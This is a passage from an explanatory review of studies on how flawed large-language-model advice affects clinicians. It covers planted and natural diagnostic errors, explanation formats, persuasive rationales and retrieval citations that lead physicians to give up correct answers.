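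The group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%, well above the 42.6% that unaided physicians scored in the earlier trial. If the errors affected only three cases, the group's average in those cases was about 62% on the raw figures or 57% on the adjusted ones. However, the later trial seems to have had easier cases or more generous marking, because physicians with good advice from the same model, GPT-4o, scored 13.5 points more in it than in the earlier trial. Adding 13.5 points to the unaided score gives about 56%, which is no higher than either estimate for the flawed cases.

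That calculation is far too rough to show that the flawed advice was harmless, because the two trials used different rubrics and easier cases may not raise everyone's score equally. But it does show that the published gap is compatible with little or no net harm. A flawed recommendation could plausibly even help in some respects. A paragraph with the wrong conclusion may still list the relevant findings or suggest a useful test, and physicians who score 43% unaided have a lot to gain from that.

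Other experiments did measure a baseline and found harm. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, biased predictions reduced hospital clinicians' accuracy below their unaided level. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI support greatly improved the chance of a right decision, while incorrect support reduced accuracy significantly below baseline. A language model's written advice could probably do similar harm. Qazi and colleagues established that the quality of the advice made a large difference to physicians who were free to ignore it, but how much of that difference came from physicians adopting the model's errors remains unknown.

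### Whether training protects clinicians

The 20 hours of training attracted much of the attention, and Amoei and colleagues write that the physicians lost accuracy "despite" it. Training did not prevent the effect in this group, but every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether training reduced it. Untrained physicians might have done just as badly or much worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out the lack of an untrained comparison group and classes the result as a signal.

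All the physicians in the team's earlier trial had also taken a 20-hour course, including those who then worked without the model. The trial therefore shows that trained physicians benefit from access to the model, but it provides no evidence about untrained ones. So it doesn't establish the claim by LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works, that access to AI tools alone is not sufficient and that training in how to evaluate their output is essential.

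*Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment in which Goh and colleagues gave GPT-4 to some of 50 physicians but did not test training as an intervention. The median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a much smaller difference than the 27.5-point adjusted gain among the trained physicians in Pakistan. Training may account for part of this contrast, but Goh's physicians already scored 74% unaided, which left much less room for improvement, and the two trials used different cases and participants.

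A course that taught physicians to get more out of good advice might not teach them to reject bad advice, and the two skills could conflict. Physicians who spend 20 hours learning that a model is useful have reason to consult it more often and take its answers more seriously, and a few hours on its failures may not offset this. An experiment could separate these effects by training a randomly chosen half of the physicians and then giving flawed advice to half of each group, but neither of the trials in Pakistan did this.

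Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave second-year medical students a lecture on the capabilities and limitations of AI, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They could apparently tell that the AI had influenced them, but not reliably whether it had helped. This study also lacked a group without the lecture, so it doesn't show whether more students would have become less accurate without it.

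Knowledge of the medical subject may protect clinicians more than knowledge of AI. In the breast-imaging experiment, residents chose the right management in 84.0% of assessments with accurate text and 67.3% with planted errors. They chose the right BI-RADS category in 72.7% of assessments with accurate text and 62.0% with planted errors, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy fell significantly among early-stage residents and remained stable among advanced ones. Advanced residents can check a wrong risk estimate against their own medical knowledge, which helps more than a general warning that models make mistakes. This protection has limits, since even the very experienced radiologists whom Dratsch and colleagues tested were right less than half the time when the suggested category was wrong.

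### General scepticism or calibrated trust

In the same issue of NEJM AI, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) set out a performance-based framework for human–AI interaction. They argue that wrong information from a colleague has the same effect as wrong information from a machine, so the result should not be treated as a special weakness for machines. They recommend calibrated trust rather than general scepticism, meaning that clinicians should rely on advice to the extent that it is likely to be right.

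The first part of the objection has good experimental support. Gaube and colleagues found that wrong advice did similar damage whether physicians believed it came from an AI or from a radiologist. Qazi and colleagues did not vary the source, so their trial cannot show that automation itself caused the errors. Their physicians might have followed the same flawed paragraphs just as often if they had been attributed to a consultant.

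The argument against general scepticism is based on the harm it would do. Amoei and colleagues sort cases into four kinds, by whether the clinician and the model would each be right alone. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, clinicians alone are wrong in 9.5% and the model alone in 7.5%. The table uses their figures to compare two crude policies.

| Clinician alone | Model alone | Share of cases | Clinician ignores the model | Clinician always follows it |
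|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 84.5% | Right | Right |
| Wrong | Right | 8.0% | Wrong | Right |
| Right | Wrong | 6.0% | Right | Wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1.5% | Wrong | Wrong |

A clinician who always ignores the model avoids adopting its errors but misses the 8% of cases in which it would have corrected a mistake. Always following the model is slightly more accurate, because it gains those cases and introduces errors in another 6%. A clinician who could tell which of the two was right whenever they disagreed would do far better than under either policy, with errors in only 1.5% of cases.

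The earlier trial in Pakistan suggests that physicians make both kinds of mistake. The model working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so they must have ignored or spoiled a lot of correct advice. But according to LUMS, physicians outperformed the model in 31% of cases. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the model seemed to have missed. Telling such physicians to be more sceptical of all the model's advice would protect their performance in those cases but worsen it in the rest.

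Qazi and colleagues can fairly reply, however, that calibrated trust is a goal, and that their trial shows why it is hard to reach. The accurate and the flawed recommendations came under the same model's name, so a physician who knew the model's exact success rate would still not have known which ones to reject. In the invented example, a clinician who knows that the model is right 92.5% of the time has a sound reason to follow it every time, and will then adopt all its errors. To catch an error, the clinician needs some sign that the particular answer is doubtful.

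If physicians miss errors in ChatGPT's advice because they are poor at judging advice from anyone, the wrong diagnosis still enters the record. The objection that bad advice from colleagues has a similar effect is strongest against the name "automation bias" and against the inference that doctors should distrust machines more than people. It doesn't refute the finding that trained physicians did much worse when the advice contained errors.

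The team has since begun to write in terms of calibration and has tested a way to achieve it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time both groups received planted errors in three cases. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light for each recommendation.

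Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the color of the light. The plan in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, was to show red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. The physicians could not question ChatGPT. They read recommendations the researchers had generated in advance, so everyone in a group saw the same text.

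Physicians with the accuracy figure and the lights scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The lights carried information about the individual case, unlike the confidence levels in the earlier chest X-ray experiment, which were random numbers and made no apparent difference. Both groups in the follow-up had AI training, so the improvement was in addition to any effect of the training. The trial cannot separate the effect of the lights from that of the accuracy figure, because the same physicians saw both. Its main result also averages over flawed and accurate advice, so some of the gain may come from physicians following good recommendations more readily.

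Planted errors may also be unusually easy for such lights to catch. The researchers wrote a flaw into ChatGPT's recommendation, and three models that had not made that mistake then judged the recommendation. When ChatGPT makes an error on its own, the other models may be prone to the same error. Amoei and colleagues cite a study by Zöller and colleagues, which found on 2,133 vignettes that models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled physicians' errors. If all three models wrongly found a diagnosis convincing, it would get a green light, and the physician would have an extra reason to believe it.

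## Explanations that make a wrong diagnosis persuasive

Researchers who plant an error in a model's advice also decide how convincing to make it. Two radiology studies published in 2026 instead used natural errors, which are false statements that a model produces unprompted and that researchers leave in place, along with the model's rationale for them. In one study, radiologists did best when the model explained its diagnosis step by step. In the other, the better the model's rationale for a wrong diagnosis, the more readily radiologists accepted it.

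### A bare diagnosis, a list or step-by-step reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose the same 20 cases, which gave 2,020 assessments. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a collection of teaching cases. Each case had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

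The researchers randomly divided the radiologists into four groups. One group of 24 worked without a model, and the others read text that an early-2024 version of GPT-4 had written about each case. A second group of 24 saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A group of 30 saw five possible diagnoses, ranked by likelihood, with a short comment on each. The remaining 23 saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, which computer scientists call a chain of thought.

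Spitzer and colleagues print all three of GPT-4's answers for one patient, a 59-year-old woman with pain in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket and signs of cancer in the liver, lymph nodes and spine. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts in the pigmented tissue of the eye. The bare answer was metastatic cancer, possibly from a melanoma of the eye. The step-by-step answer was metastatic ocular melanoma, with six supporting points. The list of possible diagnoses included metastatic carcinoma, orbital lymphoma, orbital pseudotumour, orbital sarcoma and sarcoidosis, but not melanoma.

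Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without a model (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The bare diagnosis added 5.0 points and the list 2.5, but either difference could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

The table shows how often the radiologists' final diagnosis matched the model's. For the list, only a match with the first diagnosis counts.

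| GPT-4's output | Bare diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right, explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Diagnosis wrong, explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

In the bottom row, radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis 80.0% of the time when it headed a list, compared with about 30% when it appeared alone or with step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the model's errors. The comparison with the list fits that conclusion, but the comparison with the diagnosis alone does not.

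The reasoning group's 7.2-point lead over the bare-diagnosis group must therefore have come mostly from other sources. One was the model's accuracy. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave a bare diagnosis. Each case is worth five points, so the extra correct answer could account for more than half of the lead. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning also accepted correct diagnoses slightly more often.

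The radiologists accepted correct diagnoses about as often when the explanation was wrong (94.0%) as when it was right (90.8%). If they had been using the explanation to verify the diagnosis, its errors should have made some of them hesitate. Perhaps they recognised the disease from the images and only skimmed the text. In the melanoma case, surgeons had removed the eye partly to obtain tissue, and GPT-4 listed this under the heading "Pathological Confirmation", although the description contained no laboratory result. A radiologist who agreed with the diagnosis could easily have overlooked this and then repeated a false reason for a correct diagnosis.

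### Why a list might narrow the search

A list of five diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow the model when it was wrong. This is surprising because doctors learn to write a differential diagnosis to avoid settling on the first idea that fits.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of diagnoses looks complete. A radiologist who reads five may choose the best of them and stop looking, even when none fits well. If given only one diagnosis that seems doubtful, the radiologist has to think of an alternative and can consider any disease. The researchers draw on psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's work on how people judge whether a branching diagram of possible causes is complete. They interpret it to mean that five options create a stronger illusion of completeness than fewer would. In the melanoma case, all five listed diagnoses were wrong, so anyone who trusted the list would have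 compared only wrong answers.

A sense that the list was complete can explain only some of the errors. The first diagnosis on the list was wrong in seven cases, but in three of them the correct one was second. Radiologists accepted the wrong first diagnosis at least 63% of the time on average across the seven cases. If they had always accepted it in the four cases where the correct diagnosis was missing, and never in the other three, the average would have been only 57%. Some radiologists must therefore have chosen the first diagnosis over a correct second one. The order of the list, or the model's comments on why the other diagnoses were less likely, may have influenced them more than any sense that the list was complete.

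A more ordinary explanation is that some of the list's errors were nearly correct. "Metastatic carcinoma" is wrong for the woman with the eye tumour, because melanoma is not a carcinoma, but it correctly describes a cancer that has spread. A radiologist might write something similar without any help. Spitzer and colleagues counted only fully correct diagnoses in their main analysis, but their accuracy results were similar when they gave credit for partly correct ones.

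Text length is unlikely to explain the difference between the lists and the step-by-step reasoning, since the lists averaged 209 words and the reasoning 189. A news release from LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where several of the researchers work, warns that short answers and "unelaborated lists" can create misplaced confidence. The acceptance rates don't support the warning about short answers, since they were the same for bare diagnoses and step-by-step reasoning. The lists also included some explanation, since GPT-4 gave reasons for and against most of the diseases in the printed example.

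Whatever the cause, the radiologists do not seem to have noticed it. They rated the three formats as about equally helpful.

### Few errors, and different ones

The large difference between 80.0% and 30.4% is based on very few errors. GPT-4 was wrong in five of the 20 cases with a bare diagnosis, seven with a list and four with step-by-step reasoning. The 30.4% for step-by-step reasoning means that radiologists accepted the error in 28 of 92 readings. One more mistake in this format, accepted by 18 of the 23 radiologists, would have raised the rate to 40%. Recruiting more radiologists would not solve this problem, because they would all read the same four mistakes.

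Asking GPT-4 for a list also changed which cases it got wrong, so the radiologists who saw lists faced a different set of errors. Some errors are easy to spot, while others are ones that many radiologists would make themselves. A regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right still favoured step-by-step reasoning over both other formats, but it treated all wrong diagnoses as equally persuasive, which they surely were not.

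In a stricter check, the researchers kept only cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. Radiologists were then correct in 95.8% of cases with the list, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% with the bare diagnosis and 77.6% without a model. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. The researchers point out that this check removes the cases where the model's help made the most difference. The published percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and scores this high suggest that the model was wrong in few of them, if any, so the check provides hardly any evidence about how people respond to errors.

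The radiologists saw the model's output before they gave an answer, so the acceptance rates include mistakes they would have made anyway. Results from the group without a model could show how many, but the published rates are not adjusted for them. The 80.0% figure is a good reason to test lists again, on many more errors, before a hospital decides to avoid lists.

### Better arguments for wrong answers

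Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital collected 97 natural errors from two models, compared with 16 across the three formats in the US experiment. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers evaluated 100 chest cases with help from one of the models. GPT-5 received a radiologist's written description of the images and was right in 76% of cases. GPT-4o interpreted the images itself and was right in 27%.

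RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* describes how the readers first worked through the cases without a model, then saw the suggestions and rationales in a second session. They chose from a set of possible diagnoses. The cases came from a Korean teaching series, so they were probably harder and more unusual than those in everyday practice.

The researchers scored the quality of the model's rationales. When the rationale was better, readers were less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept an incorrect one (odds ratio 1.71). Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept an incorrect suggestion (odds ratio 0.54).

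An odds ratio compares odds, and the odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If readers accept 30% of wrong suggestions, the odds of acceptance are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.71 gives odds of 0.73, or an acceptance rate of 42%. An odds ratio of 1.71 therefore does not mean that readers accept 71% more wrong suggestions. The change in percentage points depends on the starting rate, and the table shows some invented starting rates.

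| Starting acceptance of wrong suggestions | With a better rationale (odds ratio 1.71) | With greater expertise (odds ratio 0.54) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 6% |
| 30% | 42% | 19% |
| 50% | 63% | 35% |

Each odds ratio applies to one step on the researchers' scale. If a step in rationale quality is one point on their five-point scale, a rationale that scores four instead of two would raise acceptance from 30% to about 56%. A step of expertise may stand for years of training, whereas a model can write a better rationale in seconds, so the two steps are not equivalent even though their odds ratios nearly cancel (1.71 × 0.54 = 0.92).

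In one case, the model gave a good argument for a wrong diagnosis. A 50-year-old woman had a lump in the front of her chest wall, caused by a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a different tumour. Its rationale described a well-defined nodule that extended across the pleura and the space between the ribs and took up contrast dye strongly and unevenly. The rationale scored four out of five, and four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis.

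The description sounds like something a careful radiologist would write. The inference from those findings to one particular tumour is weak, because another tumour could produce a similar picture. A reader must know what else looks like that on a scan to notice this, and the rationale does not help them work it out. Some of the four may also have favoured sarcoma before they saw the suggestion.

In another case, a 61-year-old man with diabetes had mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection, and three of five readers initially missed it. After the model suggested mucormycosis, with a rationale that scored five out of five, all five readers gave the right diagnosis. A hospital that removed the rationales to protect readers from the sarcoma error might also lose corrections like this one.

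The figure of 1.71 may partly reflect the difficulty of the cases rather than the quality of the writing, because nobody randomly assigned good and bad rationales to the same wrong diagnosis. The models presumably wrote their best rationales for wrong diagnoses that fitted the findings well, and readers would find those the most tempting even without an argument. The researchers adjusted for several factors, including readers' confidence, but could not completely separate the effect of a persuasive rationale from that of a plausible mistake.

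### Who resists a persuasive error

In the Korean study, the model's confidence had the largest odds ratio, 3.82, but for a different outcome, adequate interaction between reader and model, which roughly means that the reader reached the right decision. A confident model may be right more often, so readers who follow it would do well on average, but its confidence doesn't protect them when it is wrong. The link between confidence and good decisions was weaker among experts, who have more knowledge of their own.

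Expertise also affects what the model produces. AuntMinnie credits the radiologists' written descriptions with raising accuracy from 27% to 76%, but the comparison also switched from GPT-4o to the more capable GPT-5, so the descriptions may explain only part of the gain. Better evidence comes from studies in which readers with different levels of experience write their own descriptions for a model. In AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much*, Schramm and colleagues report that the model's accuracy on brain scans rose with the experience of the reader who described them. A beginner may therefore get more wrong suggestions and be less able to recognise them.

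Yet beginners gained most from the model on those brain scans, while expert neuroradiologists improved only marginally. A second chest-imaging study by Song and colleagues also found the clearest gains among radiology residents, according to Omnicuris. Experts have less to gain because they already get more cases right. These results complicate RT Medical's advice that hospitals should not offer these models indiscriminately to trainees working outside the areas they know well. The trainees most likely to accept a persuasive error also benefit most from a correct suggestion, so the better policy depends on how often the model is wrong when they use it.

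A dermatology experiment separated the explanation from the diagnosis more cleanly than either radiology study. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on photographs of skin conditions. Participants saw an AI model's prediction either alone or with a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. GPT-4V played no part in the prediction and wrote reasons for it whether it was right or wrong.

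The lay people had to tell melanoma from a harmless mole. When the prediction was wrong, their accuracy fell by 14.6 points if they saw it alone and by 21.1 points if they also read an explanation. When it was right, their accuracy rose by 8.6 points without an explanation and by 13.4 points with one. The explanations rarely contained invented findings. In one case, GPT-4V treated the irregular shape of an unusual but benign mole as a sign of melanoma, which looked reasonable to someone who had never learned how irregular a benign mole can be.

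The physicians appeared much more resistant. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians caught the AI's errors, and Xu and colleagues describe them as resilient. However, the physicians had a harder task. They had to name the disease themselves, and without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Wrong advice could therefore hardly reduce their accuracy, and switching from one wrong diagnosis to another would not change their score. The most helpful format for the physicians was the prediction without an explanation.

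Other research suggests that written explanations can mislead clinicians too. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared text, heatmaps and a combination of the two when both the AI and its explanations were imperfect. The 85 clinicians strongly preferred explanations in language but tended to rely on them too much, and made more diagnostic errors as a result. Heatmaps and boxes had disappointing results in the earlier experiments, but heatmaps have the advantage of not presenting an argument for a diagnosis.

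### Format and persuasiveness

The two radiology studies' findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Spitzer and colleagues varied the format of GPT-4's output, such as whether it named one disease or five and whether it laid out its reasoning. Song and colleagues examined how good the model's rationales were and what happens when they are good.

Both results can be true. Suppose that radiologists accept a wrong diagnosis 25% of the time when the model argues for it badly. An odds ratio of 1.71 would raise this to about 36% when the model argues well. If half of the model's errors are argued badly and half well, radiologists would accept about 31% overall, almost the same as the rates for step-by-step reasoning and for bare diagnoses in the US experiment. Adding reasons would then make no difference on average, because the errors that bad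 reasons helped radiologists catch would offset those that good reasons led them to accept. These numbers are invented, but they show how a format can look harmless on average even though its better-argued errors mislead radiologists more often.

This would also explain why experiments outside medicine have had conflicting results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They got 72.5% right with a language model's explanations and 48.5% when they saw only its answers. With explanations, they also recovered from 47.5% of the model's wrong answers, the highest rate of any condition in the experiment. Readers can check an argument about a logic question using only the question itself, but to check one about a patient's scan they also have to know what the possible diseases look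 like.

By contrast, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations increased reliance on a model's predictions without a meaningful gain in accuracy. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and explanations weakened this ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Fewer people outperformed the model with persuasive explanations than with neutral ones. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that even on questions of everyday common sense, reasons written by language models for and against an answer both changed how plausible people found it.

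So reading the argument may help a doctor who can check it, but a doctor who can't may be better off with the diagnosis alone. But the same doctor will be in both positions in the course of a day. A thoracic radiologist who would spot the flaws in the argument for sarcoma might be convinced by an equally weak argument about a brain scan.

None of these studies randomly assigned radiologists to see the same wrong diagnosis on its own, in a list, with a weak argument or with a strong one. Such an experiment would show how much the presentation adds to a mistake's persuasiveness. It would need dozens of errors, and an unaided answer from each radiologist, to count the correct diagnoses that radiologists gave up. Xu and colleagues came closest by attaching different explanations to the same predictions, but they did not randomly vary the strength of GPT-4V's arguments.

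Newer models make the experiment more urgent. The US radiologists read output from a version of GPT-4 that was more than a year old when they took part in late 2025. A better model may produce more persuasive arguments for the mistakes it still makes. If it does, and if the Korean result reflects the effect of the argument itself, doctors will accept a larger share of those mistakes.

The studies also measured only which diagnosis the doctor gave. When GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning contained errors but reached the right diagnosis, radiologists who agreed with the diagnosis received full marks. It is unknown how many of them would have copied the false reasons into a report.

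## Citations that make wrong answers harder to resist

Citations can lead doctors to accept a wrong answer. They look safer than a persuasive rationale because a doctor can read the source and check whether it backs the answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, which many medical AI tools now use, the tool searches guidelines, textbooks or articles and passes the most relevant passages to a language model, which answers from those passages and cites them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians read such citations before deciding whether to change their answers. Their accuracy rose by almost 12 percentage points. But when physicians who had been right at first thought a citation supported a wrong answer, they usually gave up their own.

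### An exam with the sources attached

The participants were physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Three were residents, and 20 had at least ten years of experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions from a pool of 320, for 736 answers in all. The questions came from medical exam collections, and most concerned diagnosis or treatment.

The researchers built a retrieval system called CORA, which searched 72 European guidelines and a standard dermatology textbook. If the passages it found seemed insufficient, it reworded the query and searched again, at most twice. Llama-4 Scout then wrote the answer. More accurate models exist, but a hospital can run this one on its own computers and keep patient data in-house. The errors occurred naturally, and the researchers did not mention in the study invitation that some answers would be wrong.

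Each physician first answered a question alone. The physician then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, and rated each passage on the question "Does this cited text contain enough information that supports the LLM's answer?" The physician could then keep or change the first answer. Above every rating, the researchers reminded physicians to judge the support separately from whether they believed the answer. They also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that a famous source would not get a better rating.

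### What the model corrected and what it spoiled

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table shows the answers behind those percentages.

| First answer | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 498 | 23 |
| Wrong | 110 | 105 |

The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones, a net gain of 87. Thirty-seven of the 46 physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. A hospital that compared only each physician's average before and after would therefore find that one physician had got worse, and could easily miss the 23 answers that were changed from right to wrong.

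Only 17 of the 23 switches to a wrong answer followed wrong advice. In the other six, the model had agreed with the physician's original, correct answer, so the physician may have slipped or had second thoughts but did not adopt a model's error. The 17 are the closest this study comes to a count of transferred errors. They make up 2.3% of all answers and 18% of the 92 cases in which the model was wrong, by the published counts.

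Some of the changes might have happened without the model, because physicians had a second chance at every question and no group reconsidered its answers unaided. But the second chance alone seems to have made little difference to the corrections. All 110 came in cases where the model was right, and none came in the 44 cases where the physician and the model were both wrong at first.

An average score combines two abilities, accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Chanda and colleagues measured them separately with two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues had proposed:

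- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the physician switched to the right answer ÷ all cases in which the physician was first wrong and the model right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the physician kept the right answer ÷ all cases in which the physician was first right and the model wrong.

Suppose a physician starts with a wrong answer in eight cases where the model is right, and switches to the right answer in six of them. The RAIR is 6 ÷ 8, or 75%. In another five cases, the physician starts with the right answer and the model is wrong, and the physician keeps the right answer in two. The RSR is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. This physician gains six correct answers and loses three, a net gain of three despite following most of the bad advice. A physician who always followed the model would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero.

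In the study, the RAIR was 64.3% (110 of 171) and the RSR was 64.6% (31 of 48). Although the two percentages are almost equal, physicians gained 110 correct answers by following the model's advice and lost 17. They had far more chances to gain than to lose because, when exactly one of the two was right, it was the model more than three times as often as the physician.

They would have scored even higher by copying the model, which was right in 87.5% of cases. Raees and Papangelis would not call that appropriate reliance, which they describe as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. They point out that a person who always follows an accurate system is merely complying. Copying would have corrected 61 more wrong answers but changed 31 more right answers to wrong ones. That would improve the exam score, which weights every mistake equally, but whether it would be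 better in a clinic depends on which mistakes hurt patients most.

### When a passage seemed to support the answer

The researchers then divided the cases by whether the physician had judged at least one passage to support the model's answer.

| | At least one passage judged supportive | No passage judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| RSR | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

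When physicians thought a cited passage supported the model's answer, they changed their minds almost as often when the model was wrong as when it was right. They switched to the model's right answer in 77% of cases and gave up a right answer of their own in 65%. When they saw no support, the figures were 34% and 8%.

Physicians had reason to give weight to a supportive passage. Three physicians rated the passages for each of 192 questions. The model answered 92.9% of questions correctly when most raters judged the passages supportive, and 65.8% when they did not. But about 7% of the answers with supportive passages were wrong, and physicians could not identify them from the rating.

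Chanda and colleagues measured citation support through the physicians' own ratings rather than assigning it at random, so something other than the citations could explain much of the difference.

Physicians may have been persuaded first and seen support in the passage afterwards. They rated each passage after seeing the model's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have read the passage generously despite the reminder. Agreement between physicians on individual passages was only poor to moderate, which suggests that ratings depended on the reader as well as the text.

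Differences in what physicians already knew could also produce this pattern. A physician who is sure of the right answer will probably notice that the passage does not establish the wrong one, and will keep the right answer regardless of the passage. A physician who guessed correctly is less able to see the gap in the passage and has less reason to keep that answer. The first physician ends up in the group that saw no support in the passage and resisted the wrong answer more often, and the second in the group that saw support and resisted less often, even if the citation influenced neither of them.

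The cases may also have differed. A wrong answer that is close to the right one often comes with a passage that nearly fits, but such an answer would tempt physicians even without a citation. The Korean study of persuasive rationales has the same weakness.

Some of the passages may really have supported the "wrong" answer. An exam's answer key can be older than the current guideline, and a textbook can be older than both. In *Verifiable by Construction*, a study of citations to clinical guidelines, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that an outdated source can fully support a claim that is no longer accurate. Chanda and colleagues' argument that no source could truly support an incorrect answer is therefore too strong.

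The fall in RSR from 92.0% to 34.8% is also based on only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (79.2 to 100% without support, 17.2 to 52.6% with it), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, but the true difference could be much smaller than 57 points.

A larger gap in the evidence is that no group saw CORA's answers without citations. Physicians might have abandoned just as many correct answers if the model had only named its choice. Showing the passages may even have helped in the 25 cases where physicians found no support and almost always kept their own answers. The study therefore shows that physicians switched to a wrong answer more often when it looked well sourced, but not whether citations do more harm than good across all the wrong answers. An experiment could settle this by pairing the same right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages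 that only share their subject, and no passages. Chanda and colleagues propose a similar experiment.

Two studies outside this setting compared groups that received different material. Casolin and colleagues gave some participants explanations that included examples of similar cases. These participants had a higher RAIR than people who saw only which features had influenced the AI, and a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation (lower by 1.0 to 24.6%, 95% confidence interval). This is the same asymmetry, in a study that assigned participants to different explanations. The researchers could not establish whether the gains outweighed the losses.

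Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect trust, but on the general public. They invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice and randomly attached no link, one link or five links to the answers. Some people got relevant links, and others got irrelevant ones taken from earlier participants' questions. People rated answers with links as more trustworthy, and one link raised trust as much as five. They trusted answers with irrelevant links less than answers with relevant ones. When people looked at an irrelevant link, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without links.

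Of the people who saw links, 42% checked at least one, but together they checked only 9.8% of the answers that had links. A check only required holding the mouse over a number until the web address appeared. Chanda's physicians had to rate every passage before continuing, and the relevant sentences were already highlighted for them. A doctor between two patients has no such help and may be reassured just by seeing a citation. So Chanda's physicians probably read their sources more carefully than most doctors would, and they still gave up 15 of 23 correct answers when the sources seemed to support the model.

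### How a real source can accompany a wrong answer

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the person's situation. An answer can cite a real source that supports its claim but is still inadequate for that person's situation.

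In a hypothetical case, a doctor asks a model which tablet to prescribe for a pregnant woman who has rosacea with inflamed bumps. The model suggests doxycycline and cites a guideline that recommends it for this form of rosacea. The guideline is real and says what the model reports. But doctors generally avoid doxycycline in pregnancy, so the answer is wrong for this patient. If the doctor checks the guideline, the cited passage will make the suggestion seem more credible.

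It can also be hard to see that a real source doesn't support the claim it is cited for. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes GPT-4 recommending a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, a device that sends current through the heart in one direction. The source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less energy. A hurried reader would find a real page about defibrillator doses and might well check no further.

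In *Deceptive Grounding*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) studied a related error, in which a model presents evidence about one drug as if it concerned another. Every statement in such an answer can be traced to a real document, so the answer passes the usual automated checks for hallucination. They tested a system already in use on 740 drug-disease pairs and found the error in 7.8% of them. The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs, presumably because there is less to find about them and the search returns studies of related drugs. In tests designed to provoke the error, rates across 13 models ranged from 8% to 87%, and models with extra medical training were among the worst.

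These are also the drugs that doctors know least about. A dermatologist would notice at once if a study was about the wrong antibiotic, but might not notice if a trial tested the wrong drug from a new family of drugs with similar names.

### How often medical citations fail

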